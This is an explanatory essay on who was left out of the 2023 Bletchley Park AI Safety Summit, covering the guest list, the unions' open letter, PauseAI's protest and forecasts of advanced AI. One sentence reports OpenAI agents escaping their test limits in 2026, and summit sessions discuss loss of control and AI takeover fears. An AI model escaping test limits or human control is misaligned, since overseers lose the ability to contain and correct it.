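# Who was left out of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit: the guest list, the open letter, the protest and the AI Fringe

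## The guest list and the government's case for a small summit

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first intergovernmental meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park, a wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced it in June. Its best-known product is the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks and benefits of AI endorsed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Guests came by invitation only. In an open letter, trade unions and rights groups objected that the organisers had left out the people AI already affects, and PauseAI campaigners came to the site to demand a halt to AI development. In the same week, the AI Fringe (2023), an independent series of events in London and elsewhere, tried to broaden the discussion.

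### A narrow subject and a short list

The case for a small summit starts with its subject. The UK government's official introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), centred the agenda on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The agenda covered single-task systems only where they might have dangerous capabilities. Officials singled out misuse, such as a model helping somebody mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system does not act as people intend.

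Bias, misinformation and mass automation fell outside the main agenda. Officials did not deny that these problems were serious, but argued that a summit on them would duplicate existing work. They said the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7 were already addressing them internationally, and that the government's own white paper on AI regulation did so in the UK.

This largely determined who would come. If a meeting is about models that only a few companies can build, those companies have to be there, along with governments that might regulate them and researchers who study such models. An expert on automated hiring has a much weaker claim to a place. The official introduction promised a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives who had "already done thinking in this area". Civil society was a later addition. In July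 2023 the Labour MP Darren Jones asked what consultation on the summit the government had held with civil society, and the reply, which Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces, listed only countries, companies and researchers as participants. In a later answer, on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament, ministers said they looked forward to welcoming civil society as well.

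Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, explained the size of the guest list in a thread on X in October. Tech Monitor quoted him as saying there would be about 100 attendees, "roughly split" between cabinet ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and international civil society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reports that he cited the small size of Bletchley Park and his wish for a tightly focused discussion rather than one on the scale of the COP climate conferences. Many startups wanted to come, but Clifford said the companies present would be those building the most powerful models. He denied that this would let them "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. In his view, firms with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, and firms with a narrower focus should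 be free to innovate.

That argument is stronger than it may sound, and Clifford expanded on it a week after the summit in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times as much investment and to have capabilities that not even their makers could predict. He had joined the department only ten weeks earlier. If time was that short, there was a good case for getting ministers and chief executives into one room quickly and holding the big conference later.

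*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, recounts that whether to include China was a key question for the organisers. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the declaration. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) later argued for a narrow remit for AI summits in general in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo whose thirty authors include two from Google DeepMind. They wrote that a clear scope avoids duplication, attracts participants and makes progress easier, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. A wide scope, they said, brings in many more technology companies and risks entangling the talks in older disputes such as social media regulation. But they also recommended a second, more diverse track alongside the core track on advanced AI.

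Keeping the summit small probably did little to produce the declaration, which came out on the first day, so governments must have settled most of the text beforehand. It probably mattered more to the second day's agreement that governments would test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists only ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as parties to that session. Clifford told MPs that day two had a separate invitation list, and that the organisers never meant China to join the testing talks, because Chinese and western AI companies operate in separate markets. It is hard to imagine a summit of thousands reaching such a deal. But the deal needed only about twenty parties, so it doesn't show who should have had the other seats on day one.

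The size of the building is a weaker reason, since the government chose the venue. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, conceded in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that the limit was a "downside of Bletchley Park", though he thought it had imposed focus and discipline. The limit also proved flexible. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 representatives took part over the two days, 50% more than Clifford had announced.

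Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he regarded unacceptable bias in an AI system as a safety risk, and that the first day had included a session on what happens as AI spreads through society. Government researchers had opened one roundtable by demonstrating a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. He offered this to rebut reports that the organisers had excluded the topic. It is a good defence of the agenda, but it somewhat weakens the argument about guests, because if bias was on the programme, a narrow programme doesn't explain why so few of the people who work on bias were there.

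### The events beforehand

For everybody without a seat, the government's answer was the programme of events that led up to the summit. Four were official:

- the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on 11 October, about British strengths in AI safety
- the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, on 12 October, about AI for the public good
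- techUK, the technology industry's trade body, on 17 October, about opportunities and risks
- the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, on 25 October, about risks across scientific disciplines

More events followed, with the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution among the partners, and officials counted 24 in all. According to the summary of this engagement in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, ministers attended most of the events, and hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations took part. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also held a roundtable with civil society groups, and the public could ask her and Clifford questions online.

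Participants broadly agreed that the frontier risks on the summit's agenda were real, but they also raised many issues that were not central to it: bias and discrimination, jobs (particularly in the creative industries), deepfakes and disinformation, financial crime, and autonomous weapons. Some worried that complex regulation would favour the technology giants over small firms. The British Academy's event was a private roundtable of officials and academics. *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), the Academy's note of the discussion, is blunter than the government's summary and warns that dwelling on speculative, long-term risks may undermine public confidence that anyone is addressing the present ones.

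The government cautioned that the views in its summary were neither policy nor a consensus. It said that some came from many participants and others from "at least one", and that nobody had to supply evidence. The caveat is honest, but readers cannot tell whether one participant or many raised the worry about jobs.

Participants in the four official events came too late to change the summit's purpose. Officials had published its five objectives on 4 September, five weeks before the first event, and the summary appeared the day before the summit opened. Participants may well have influenced the roundtables, and the session on social harms suggests that somebody did. All four hosts of the official events also had places at Bletchley.

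### The list of 31 October

The list of confirmed attendees, also part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, has 120 entries: 46 under "academia and civil society", 40 from industry, 27 governments besides the host, and 7 multilateral organisations such as the United Nations and the European Commission. On the same day, the official introduction still gave the expected number of participants as around 100.

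The first category is a mixed bag. Sorted by what the organisations mainly do, it looks like this.

| Kind of organisation | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, academies and research institutes | 24 | Alan Turing Institute; Berkman Center (Harvard); Blavatnik School of Government; British Academy; Chinese Academy of Sciences; Columbia; ETH AI Center; Institute for Advanced Study; Liverpool John Moores; Mila; Cordoba; National University of Singapore; Oxford Internet Institute; Royal Society; Stanford Cyber Policy Institute; Stanford; Technology Innovation Institute; Montréal; Cork; Birmingham; Berkeley; Oxford; Southern California; Virginia |
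| General think tanks | 3 | Brookings Institution; Carnegie Endowment; RAND Corporation |
| Groups focused on catastrophic risk | 6 | Alignment Research Center; Centre for AI Safety; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Centre for the Governance of AI; Concordia AI; Future of Life Institute |
| Rights and accountability groups | 6 | Ada Lovelace Institute; African Commission on Human and People's Rights; AI Now Institute; Algorithmic Justice League; Centre for Democracy and Technology; Mozilla Foundation |
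| Funders and others | 7 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; Cohere for AI; Collective Intelligence Project; Open Philanthropy; Partnership on AI; Real ML; Responsible AI UK |

Some of these placings are arguable. The Centre for the Governance of AI could be listed with the think tanks, and the Ada Lovelace Institute with the research institutes, but moving them would not change the overall breakdown much. More than half the entries in the category are academic, and Oxford accounts for three of them, through the university itself, its school of government and its internet institute. The rest include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state research funder whose chair was Matt Clifford, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company listed separately under industry.

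No trade union appears, in this category or any other. Nor does any organisation of patients, tenants, benefit claimants or migrants.

When an MP remarked that some organisations felt left out, Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, replied that reporters had "massively oversold" the division between groups worried about present risks and groups worried about existential ones. He said the civil society list did not lean to either side, and the sorting supports him, with six groups on each. (Apollo Research and Conjecture, both known for their work on catastrophic risk, were on the industry list, which tips the balance a little.) The organisers did not screen out dissent either. The Algorithmic Justice League and AI Now are well-known critics of the industry, and AI Now and Mozilla also signed the open letter, according to the TUC, the British union federation.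 But the six groups focused on present risks research, campaign or, in the African Commission's case, monitor rights on behalf of other people, unlike a union, whose members elect it to speak for them.

The industry list does not fit well with Clifford's explanation. Only companies building the most powerful models were supposed to come, but the organisers identified nine such developers for the day-two invitations, and the full list has forty industry entries. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among them, including 16 startups or scaleups, and found that half of the forty had their headquarters in the United States. Darktrace sells cybersecurity and Helsing makes defence technology. There may have been good reasons to invite both, but neither was building the largest general-purpose models. If the organisers could make exceptions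 for them, they could also have made one for a union.

These figures count organisations, not people. One entry could represent a single junior researcher or several executives. Meta has one entry but sent both its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg. Clifford's rough split into quarters therefore can't be checked. Industry had a third of the entries and rights and accountability groups had one in twenty, but their shares of the seats could have been higher or lower. The list also covers only those who accepted, so it doesn't show whether a union was invited and declined.

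### Secrecy, and a defence

Much of the bad feeling arose in the weeks before the government published a guest list. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page went up on 25 September, and the page's update log shows that the attendees were added on 31 October. While people were still guessing, Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that the summit risked becoming a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". About two weeks before the summit opened, Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* reported that The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, had asked the technology department for the guest list several times without success. In the same article, Abigail Burke of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, argued that technology companies had an interest in steering the discussion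 towards a theoretical future. A guest writer for UKTN (2023) made a similar complaint about transparency on behalf of startups, and Labour's shadow technology minister, Alex Davies-Jones, told PoliticsHome that the government had kept the opposition "in the dark".

The department replied that it was normal not to confirm attendees so far in advance. That is a fair reason for not naming heads of government, but a poor one for withholding the names of universities and charities until the eve of the meeting, when it was too late for any group that found its field missing to do anything about it. Ministers told an MP who asked about BGI, a Chinese genomics group, that they had considered national security in choosing whom to invite, according to Parallel Parliament, but they published no further criteria apart from the general ones.

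The government remained reticent after the summit. When asked in November for the invitation and attendance lists, the minister Saqib Bhatti pointed to the list of organisations (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In January 2024, he cited data protection and promised a more detailed list "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024), but none seems to have appeared.

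The best defence of the event from outside government came from Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He had been a guest on the first day, and the Blavatnik School of Government, where he teaches, was one of Oxford's three entries on the list. In the school's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he wrote that some of the right people had obviously not been there. Theอ conversation needed to include far more than a hundred or so people, and countries like Nigeria and Brazil would want a greater say. But he thought the range of expertise was wide, and that bringing in China mattered more than any omission, because no rules would be truly global without Beijing's signature. His main argument was that "the alternative was not a better summit" but no summit at all. Engineers had built the internet without security in mind because no such meeting took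 place in time, and in 2023 Britain was not competing with other hosts who might have done it better.

Several of Martin's colleagues were less satisfied with the summit. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), where Martin gave a shorter version of the same defence, the philosopher John Tasioulas called for "serious democratic participation" instead of a process dominated by technocratic elites. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the focus on frontier AI had sidelined a decade of research on existing harms. Mari Sako, who studies the professions, noted that professional associations had no explicit role in the summit.

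Martin argues persuasively that Britain was right to hold the summit. Though flawed, the meeting was worth having because it put China and the United States behind one text, and a much larger one quite possibly could not have been organised in the time. His argument is weaker as a defence of the guest list. The organisers could have changed the list of 120 organisations and still held the summit, and he does not explain why none of the extra places went to a union when the gathering grew from 100 people to about 150.

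## The objections of unions, rights groups and invited organisations

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 member unions have 5.5 million members, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, a campaign to give communities more say over data and AI.

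Much of the letter's support came from unions. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists among the British signatories. The American, European and international union federations also signed, and the international one represents 191 million workers. The human rights organisations included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Article 19 and Access Now. Consumers International, the children's rights group 5Rights and the technology organisations Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed too. Individual signatories included Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

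Some reports, such as the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*, also list the Alan Turing Institute as a signatory. This is probably a misreading of the organisers' press release, Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), which mentions only "individuals associated to" the institute. It would have been odd for the institute itself to sign, since it had hosted one of the official preparatory events and had a place at Bletchley.

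The signatories' examples of harm were all from the present. They wrote that people were being fired by algorithm, or unfairly profiled for loans because of their identity or postcode. They said that the police were using discredited software to predict crime, that authoritarian biometric surveillance was in use, and that a handful of technology companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. They did not ask Sunak to drop the risks of frontier AI, but argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They wanted the communities most exposed to those harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work after it.

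The letter claimed that the summit had marginalised workers and affected communities, that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited", that the agenda favoured remote risks over present harms, and that companies were helping to write their own rules. The signatories had not seen the guest list, which the government published the day after the letter.

### Workers and affected communities

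The guest list included no trade unions, which supports the claim about workers, and a parliamentary answer strongly suggests that the organisers had not invited any. Baroness O'Grady, a former general secretary of the TUC, had asked what plans ministers had to invite a TUC representative. In his reply of 26 October, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023), Viscount Camrose did not answer that part of the question, though he surely would have if the government had invited the TUC. He said that the summit was "not focused on AI’s impact on the labour market and workers’ rights", thanked union representatives for their engagement so far and looked forward to more of it after the summit.

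People with direct experience of harm were treated no better. In June a peer asked how the government would ensure that they were represented, along with academia and civil society. Camrose's answer, also on Parallel Parliament, began with countries, technology companies and researchers.

Camrose's reason for leaving workers' rights off the agenda applies to some of the letter's examples. Software that ranks job applicants or dismisses couriers is usually built for that one task, and the summit was about general-purpose models. But Sunak (2023) undercut this argument the day Camrose gave it, predicting in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* a transformation as far-reaching as the industrial revolution or the coming of electricity. If Sunak was right, workers had as much reason to care about frontier models as about hiring software.

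Paddy Lillis, who leads the shop workers' union Usdaw, said in its *Global Summit on AI Safety* that it was no surprise that a Conservative prime minister would not engage with unions, even though they had helped to devise the furlough scheme during the pandemic. Party politics may be part of the explanation, but unions were not alone in complaining. In the Commons debate of 9 November, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked why the government had excluded the creative industries, which he described as "bitterly disappointed". Scottish National Party MPs made the same complaint about the devolved governments.

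Michelle Donelan told the SNP that AI was not a devolved matter and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland. She told Brennan that the summit had lasted only two days and had concentrated on frontier AI, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend". She and other ministers had met the creative industries at roundtables beforehand. Her answer to Brennan is reasonable for the summit itself, but it doesn't explain the preparatory events, where space was much less of a problem. The UK government named six partners for those events, including the industry body techUK but no unions.

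### "Selective and limited"

AI Now and Mozilla both signed the letter, and AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation were on the UK government's attendee list, so the organisers had not shut out all their critics. In a comment that the TUC published with the letter, Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group accused the government of excluding people experiencing harms and "other critical expert and activist voices". She was largely right about the people experiencing harms but largely wrong about the critical experts, though she was speaking the day before the list came out.

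The letter itself was worded more carefully. "Selective and limited" involvement is consistent with two signatories having invitations. None of the three coordinators was on the guest list, and neither were Amnesty, Liberty, Privacy International, Article 19 or Access Now. The organisers invited researchers who study algorithmic harm, but almost none of the groups that take up cases or organise the people affected.

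The selection was also narrow geographically. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based attendee from the non-profit REAL ML, asked in TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) why a supposedly global conversation had drawn mostly American and British civil society. Of the twelve groups on the guest list that work mainly on rights and accountability or on catastrophic risk, ten are American or British. The other two are the African Commission on Human and People's Rights and Concordia AI, based in Beijing. Marda also said that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

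By the second day, few civil society representatives were in the room. The AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* describes its executive director, Amba Kak, as one of three at the summit table. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told ministers and chief executives that "woefully few" such voices were present, and hoped that the next summits would include a broader and more diverse group.

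The most telling evidence comes from a joint statement that some of the guests signed on 1 November, while the summit was still going on. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) has twelve signatories. Seven are organisations:

- Ada Lovelace Institute
- AI Now Institute
- Algorithmic Justice League
- Center for Democracy & Technology
- Centre for Long-Term Resilience
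- REAL ML
- Responsible AI UK

The other five are individual researchers: Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Camille François of Columbia, Chinasa Okolo of Brookings, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Mozilla, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford.

They asked governments first to enforce the laws that already applied to AI, and then to add new ones that would require independent testing, establish legal liability when things went wrong and let regulators impose sanctions. They argued that voluntary measures were not enough, and that the car, aerospace and life sciences industries showed that binding safety rules were compatible with innovation. They said research meant to guide policy had to be independent of industry, and that regulators and researchers, not companies, should set the terms on which outside evaluators got access to systems. They also wanted researchers to study AI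 where people use it, and to ask whether AI was the right tool for the job.

The signatories then wrote that only a small subset of civil society had been invited, so their views were "the perspectives of a limited few" and could not stand in for the communities that AI affects. They had been invited themselves, so they lacked a rejected applicant's obvious motive for calling the guest list too narrow. They also did not all come from one camp, since the Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on extreme risks. But most of the civil society guests did not sign, and the signatories do not include several of the best-known groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety.

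### Remote risks and present harms

Amnesty International put the complaint about the agenda most concretely. In his speech, Sunak had cited "clamping down on benefit fraudsters" as an example of how the public sector was using AI. Damini Satija, who headed Amnesty's work on algorithmic accountability, replied in *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) that Britain's welfare department had already used such technology in a way that unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims, and its victims were still waiting for justice. Satija wanted the summit to move governments towards regulation that protects human rights rather than dwell on "alarmist narratives".

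Her examples also show what the government's framing left out. The summit focused mainly on two dangers, criminals or terrorists misusing a model and a model slipping out of control. The Dutch case involved a different danger, a government using AI on its own citizens. Ministers were less likely to put that on an agenda, and an outside rights group would have been well placed to raise it.

Sunak had serious reasons for concentrating on catastrophe. In a speech at the Royal Society, he said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity might lose control of it completely. He said people need not lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" and many of the developers were themselves giving warnings. He also argued that governments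 should evaluate these risks, because only the developers were then testing the models and only states could properly assess threats to national security.

That is a good case for holding a summit on severe risks, even if they are unlikely. The risks also look less remote now than in 2023. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to a minister, asked about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits that July. Kak's answer to the prime minister was weaker. She repeated a remark by Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, that being refused health cover or going to prison because of faulty facial recognition is existential for the person concerned. It is a good line, but it changes the meaning of "existential" and doesn't answer Sunak's point about scale.

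To justify leaving present harms aside, however, Sunak also needed somebody else to be dealing with them. The government said that its existing regulators were. Six days after the summit, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed Emran Mian on this. He said that the Information Commissioner was already taking enforcement action and that the government had seen no evidence of regulators lacking powers. But he couldn't tell the committee whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, noted that public bodies had published only six reports under the government's voluntary standard for disclosing their use of algorithms. The King's Speech, the day before the hearing, had contained no AI bill. This evidence gave the critics good reason to doubt that regulators were dealing with present harms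 adequately.

The letter was right about the balance of subjects discussed at the summit. On the first day, guests met in eight roundtables, and the chairs' summaries are in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Four sessions were about risks. Three of these dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including crime, elections and inequality. The other four sessions asked what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

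The content of the sessions was less one-sided than their titles. Participants in the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control, although they could not rule it out. Participants in the misuse session thought models already on sale made attacks "slightly easier" for unskilled people. In the session on society, chaired by Schaake, participants called the known risks of frontier AI an existential threat to democracy and civil rights, and urged governments to involve a wide cross-section of citizens. Participants in the policymakers' session insisted on addressing existing risks as well as emerging ones, and those in the scientists' session said that "we need to hear from the public".

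The summit did address present harms. Kak told TIME that its scope seemed to have shifted late in the process to include them, and she welcomed the change. But the harms on the programme were mostly broad ones. The session summaries do not mention dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions, predictive policing or biometric surveillance. Each summary is only a few bullet points, so somebody may well have raised these subjects without the chair recording it, but if so, they did not become priorities.

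### Who writes the rules

The letter's final charge was that the companies building frontier systems now wanted to shape the rules for those systems. Kak went further, telling TIME that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

In her speech to the summit, Kak said that people there were treating ever larger models as inevitable. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data, and a few companies control most of the supply. She named Nvidia for chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the cloud. A safety policy that takes this growth for granted may therefore strengthen the same companies, even if nobody behaves corruptly, and she warned that even regulation would entrench them if industry set its tone. Cori Crider, director of the legal campaign group Foxglove,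 made a related point in The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), where she said that monopoly was the big thing missing from the summit. Meta had kept its users despite a coroner's finding that harmful posts on Instagram had contributed to the death of the teenager Molly Russell, and Crider attributed this to a lack of real competition.

Matt Clifford rejected the charge when he appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said the large corporations had to open their models to testing, while a small firm using one of those models would face no new burden.

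The roundtable summaries give him some support, since a fully captured summit would be unlikely to have published the conclusions in them. Participants in the session on developers' responsibilities agreed that company policies were "just the baseline" and could not replace government standards and regulation. Participants in the session on loss of control raised the possibility of a pause in some aspects of frontier development, and those in the scientists' session warned about concentrated power.

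The actual agreements were much gentler on the companies. Before the summit, the government had got the leading developers to publish their safety policies, but the companies had written these themselves. The testing agreement reached on the second day was voluntary. Clifford acknowledged to MPs that the parties could "in theory" walk away from it the next day, though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. In the Commons, Labour's Matt Rodda asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating. Donelan offered no enforcement mechanism. She answered that a law would take about a year, while the next models were due within six months, and that it was better to understand the problem first. She accepted that the government would "eventually have to legislate".

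Her point about timing is a fair defence of making a voluntary deal in November 2023, but not much of a reason for leaving it voluntary. The government and its own guests disagreed on that. Sunak and the civil society participants both said that companies should not be marking their own homework. Sunak's remedy was a public institute that would test the models, while the participants wanted testing backed by law. Kak welcomed the momentum towards independent tests, but called the agreement "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national regulation, and said there must be enforceable consequences for any harms the tests found.

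Later events have supported her view that voluntary promises are fragile. In August 2025, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a cross-party group of parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international safety commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without details of its safety testing. They made the accusation in an open letter and could do nothing more about the release.

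## PauseAI's protest at Bletchley Park

PauseAI campaigners wrote the letter that those parliamentarians signed, as Miller recounts in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). In 2023 the group had come to Bletchley Park to ask governments to stop the development of frontier AI altogether, a far more drastic demand than asking for details of a company's safety tests.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he had earlier co-founded Argu, an online platform meant to involve people in decision-making. The sudden growth of AI after ChatGPT's release had alarmed him. "I cry every other day," he told Meaker (2023) in *Safety First*, a WIRED profile.

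### The protests before the summit

In Britain the movement began with Alistair Stewart, a master's student, and Joseph Miller, a research engineer who now directs PauseAI UK. *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023) describes them outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross in May 2023, with a banner and a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies.

PauseAI lists 13 protests before the summit, about half of them in London, and marks two as not officially its own. The first London protest consisted of two campaigners and a table. In June, PauseAI (2023) announced a protest at the government's Office for AI, where volunteers would urge Britain to take the lead on a pause. PauseAI (2023) also announced simultaneous protests in eight countries for 21 October, with the British one in Parliament Square. It expected them to be the largest ever for an AI moratorium.

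### Outside the fence

For its protest on 1 November, PauseAI (2023) called for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development. It wanted policymakers to apply regulations and hardware restrictions before a model was trained, arguing that it is very hard to stop a new capability from spreading once someone has built it. It told companies that many of them were scared of AI but locked in a race, and asked them to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. It also urged the summit's guests to be "the adult in the room" and put safety above economic growth.

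The protesters did not get near the guests. In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, a report for the Islington Tribune, Rowley (2023) described high metal fences and road blocks in heavy rain, with tens of police officers on bikes, on horses and on foot. Reporters could not get close enough to see the grass. The protesters' placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, said of his eight-year-old sister, "I would like her to live to become an adult," and he didn't think the world was on track for that. He expected any intelligence smarter than humans to take the resources people need or to make the planet unliveable through indifference, and he doubted the summit would do enough to prevent it.

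No reliable count of the crowd seems to exist, and neither PauseAI nor the Tribune gave a number. Miller wrote that, as of about 2025, the British group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, which sets an upper limit for Bletchley. A reader of his article roughly estimated that the earliest protests on its chart, which starts in November 2023, drew about 20 people each. Miller called the reader's comments "basically valid" but said all such figures were rough.

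The open letter reached far more people than the protest. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023) lists 27 digital items about the letter over eight days, in outlets from the Financial Times to the Houston Chronicle. PauseAI's page on the protest mentions one report, in New Scientist, but there was at least one more, in the Tribune.

### A different complaint

PauseAI was much kinder about the government than the letter's signatories were. "The UK is on a roll," PauseAI wrote, crediting ministers with acknowledging virtually every risk from AI, investing £100 million in safety and organising the summit. But it objected that they did not plan to halt anything. The signatories thought the focus on severe risks was drawing attention away from present harms, while PauseAI thought the government had picked the right subject but was treating it with too little urgency.

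The PauseAI protesters were the people most visibly shut out of Bletchley Park, but none of their demands concerned the guest list. One of the invited groups, the Future of Life Institute, shared their general view. It was behind the open letter that had called that spring for a six-month pause. More than 33,000 people signed the letter, according to *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023).

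The two camps had more in common than their slogans suggest. Stewart told Foot before the October protest that he worried about job losses, disinformation and government surveillance, and only then mentioned an AI takeover. In its October material, PauseAI made two complaints that could have come from the unions: that lobbying was to blame for the lack of strong legislation, and that politicians were mostly meeting the chief executives of AI companies.

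Matt Clifford had rejected a pause before the protest at Bletchley. PauseAI's October press release quoted him as saying that "Pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" from the summit. But earlier that year, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*, he had called even the short-term risks "pretty scary", though he disowned headlines claiming he had predicted mass deaths within two years.

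Calling an indefinite pause "premature" was defensible in November 2023. Even the guests who discussed loss of control at the summit saw no existential risk in current models, and a pause would have given up a lot of useful technology to guard against later models. PauseAI's best answer was that laws take years to write, so a government that waits for a dangerous model before it starts drafting has probably waited too long.

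### Billboards, polls and targeted adverts

Other groups campaigned around the summit. Control AI wanted strict limits on scaling, the training of ever larger models. It campaigned in London on a larger scale than Campaign for AI Safety, which paid for a few billboards asking for a pause on scaling. Control AI also commissioned a YouGov poll of the British public. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that 74% of respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, and 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Despite this support, a British petition for a worldwide moratorium, which Campaign for AI Safety promoted in the same message, had 48 signatures.

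While the PauseAI protesters at the gate thought the summit was too relaxed about extinction, another campaign group, The Citizens, thought it was looking too far ahead. "AI risks aren't frontier, they're here," said its director, Clara Maguire. On 30 October the group held a People's AI Summit, which it described as an "antidote" to the government's. On the second day of the government's summit, it aimed online adverts at people in and around Bletchley Park, with AI-generated images mocking Sunak as a servant of the technology platforms. The adverts were meant to let delegates experience for themselves how digitally altered images target people, according to The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads*.

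### How near the severe risks are

This disagreement was partly about timing. The letter treated the severe risks as remote, while PauseAI thought they might be three years away. Meindertsma said in the press release that forecasters in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055, and that the average prediction had since moved to 2026. On its web page, PauseAI cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the predicted date of the first artificial general intelligence had moved from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months. It accused the government of relying on estimates from before ChatGPT. Meta's Nick Clegg dismissed public fears about AI, comparing them to past "moral panic" over video games and the bicycle (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*).

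With 2026 almost over, the forecast was too early on a strict definition. In a November report for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) says that even the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. But the older dates of 2047 and 2055 now look much less accurate.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

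The forecasters' biggest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it covers only one company. The forecasters published quickly and admitted that their modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

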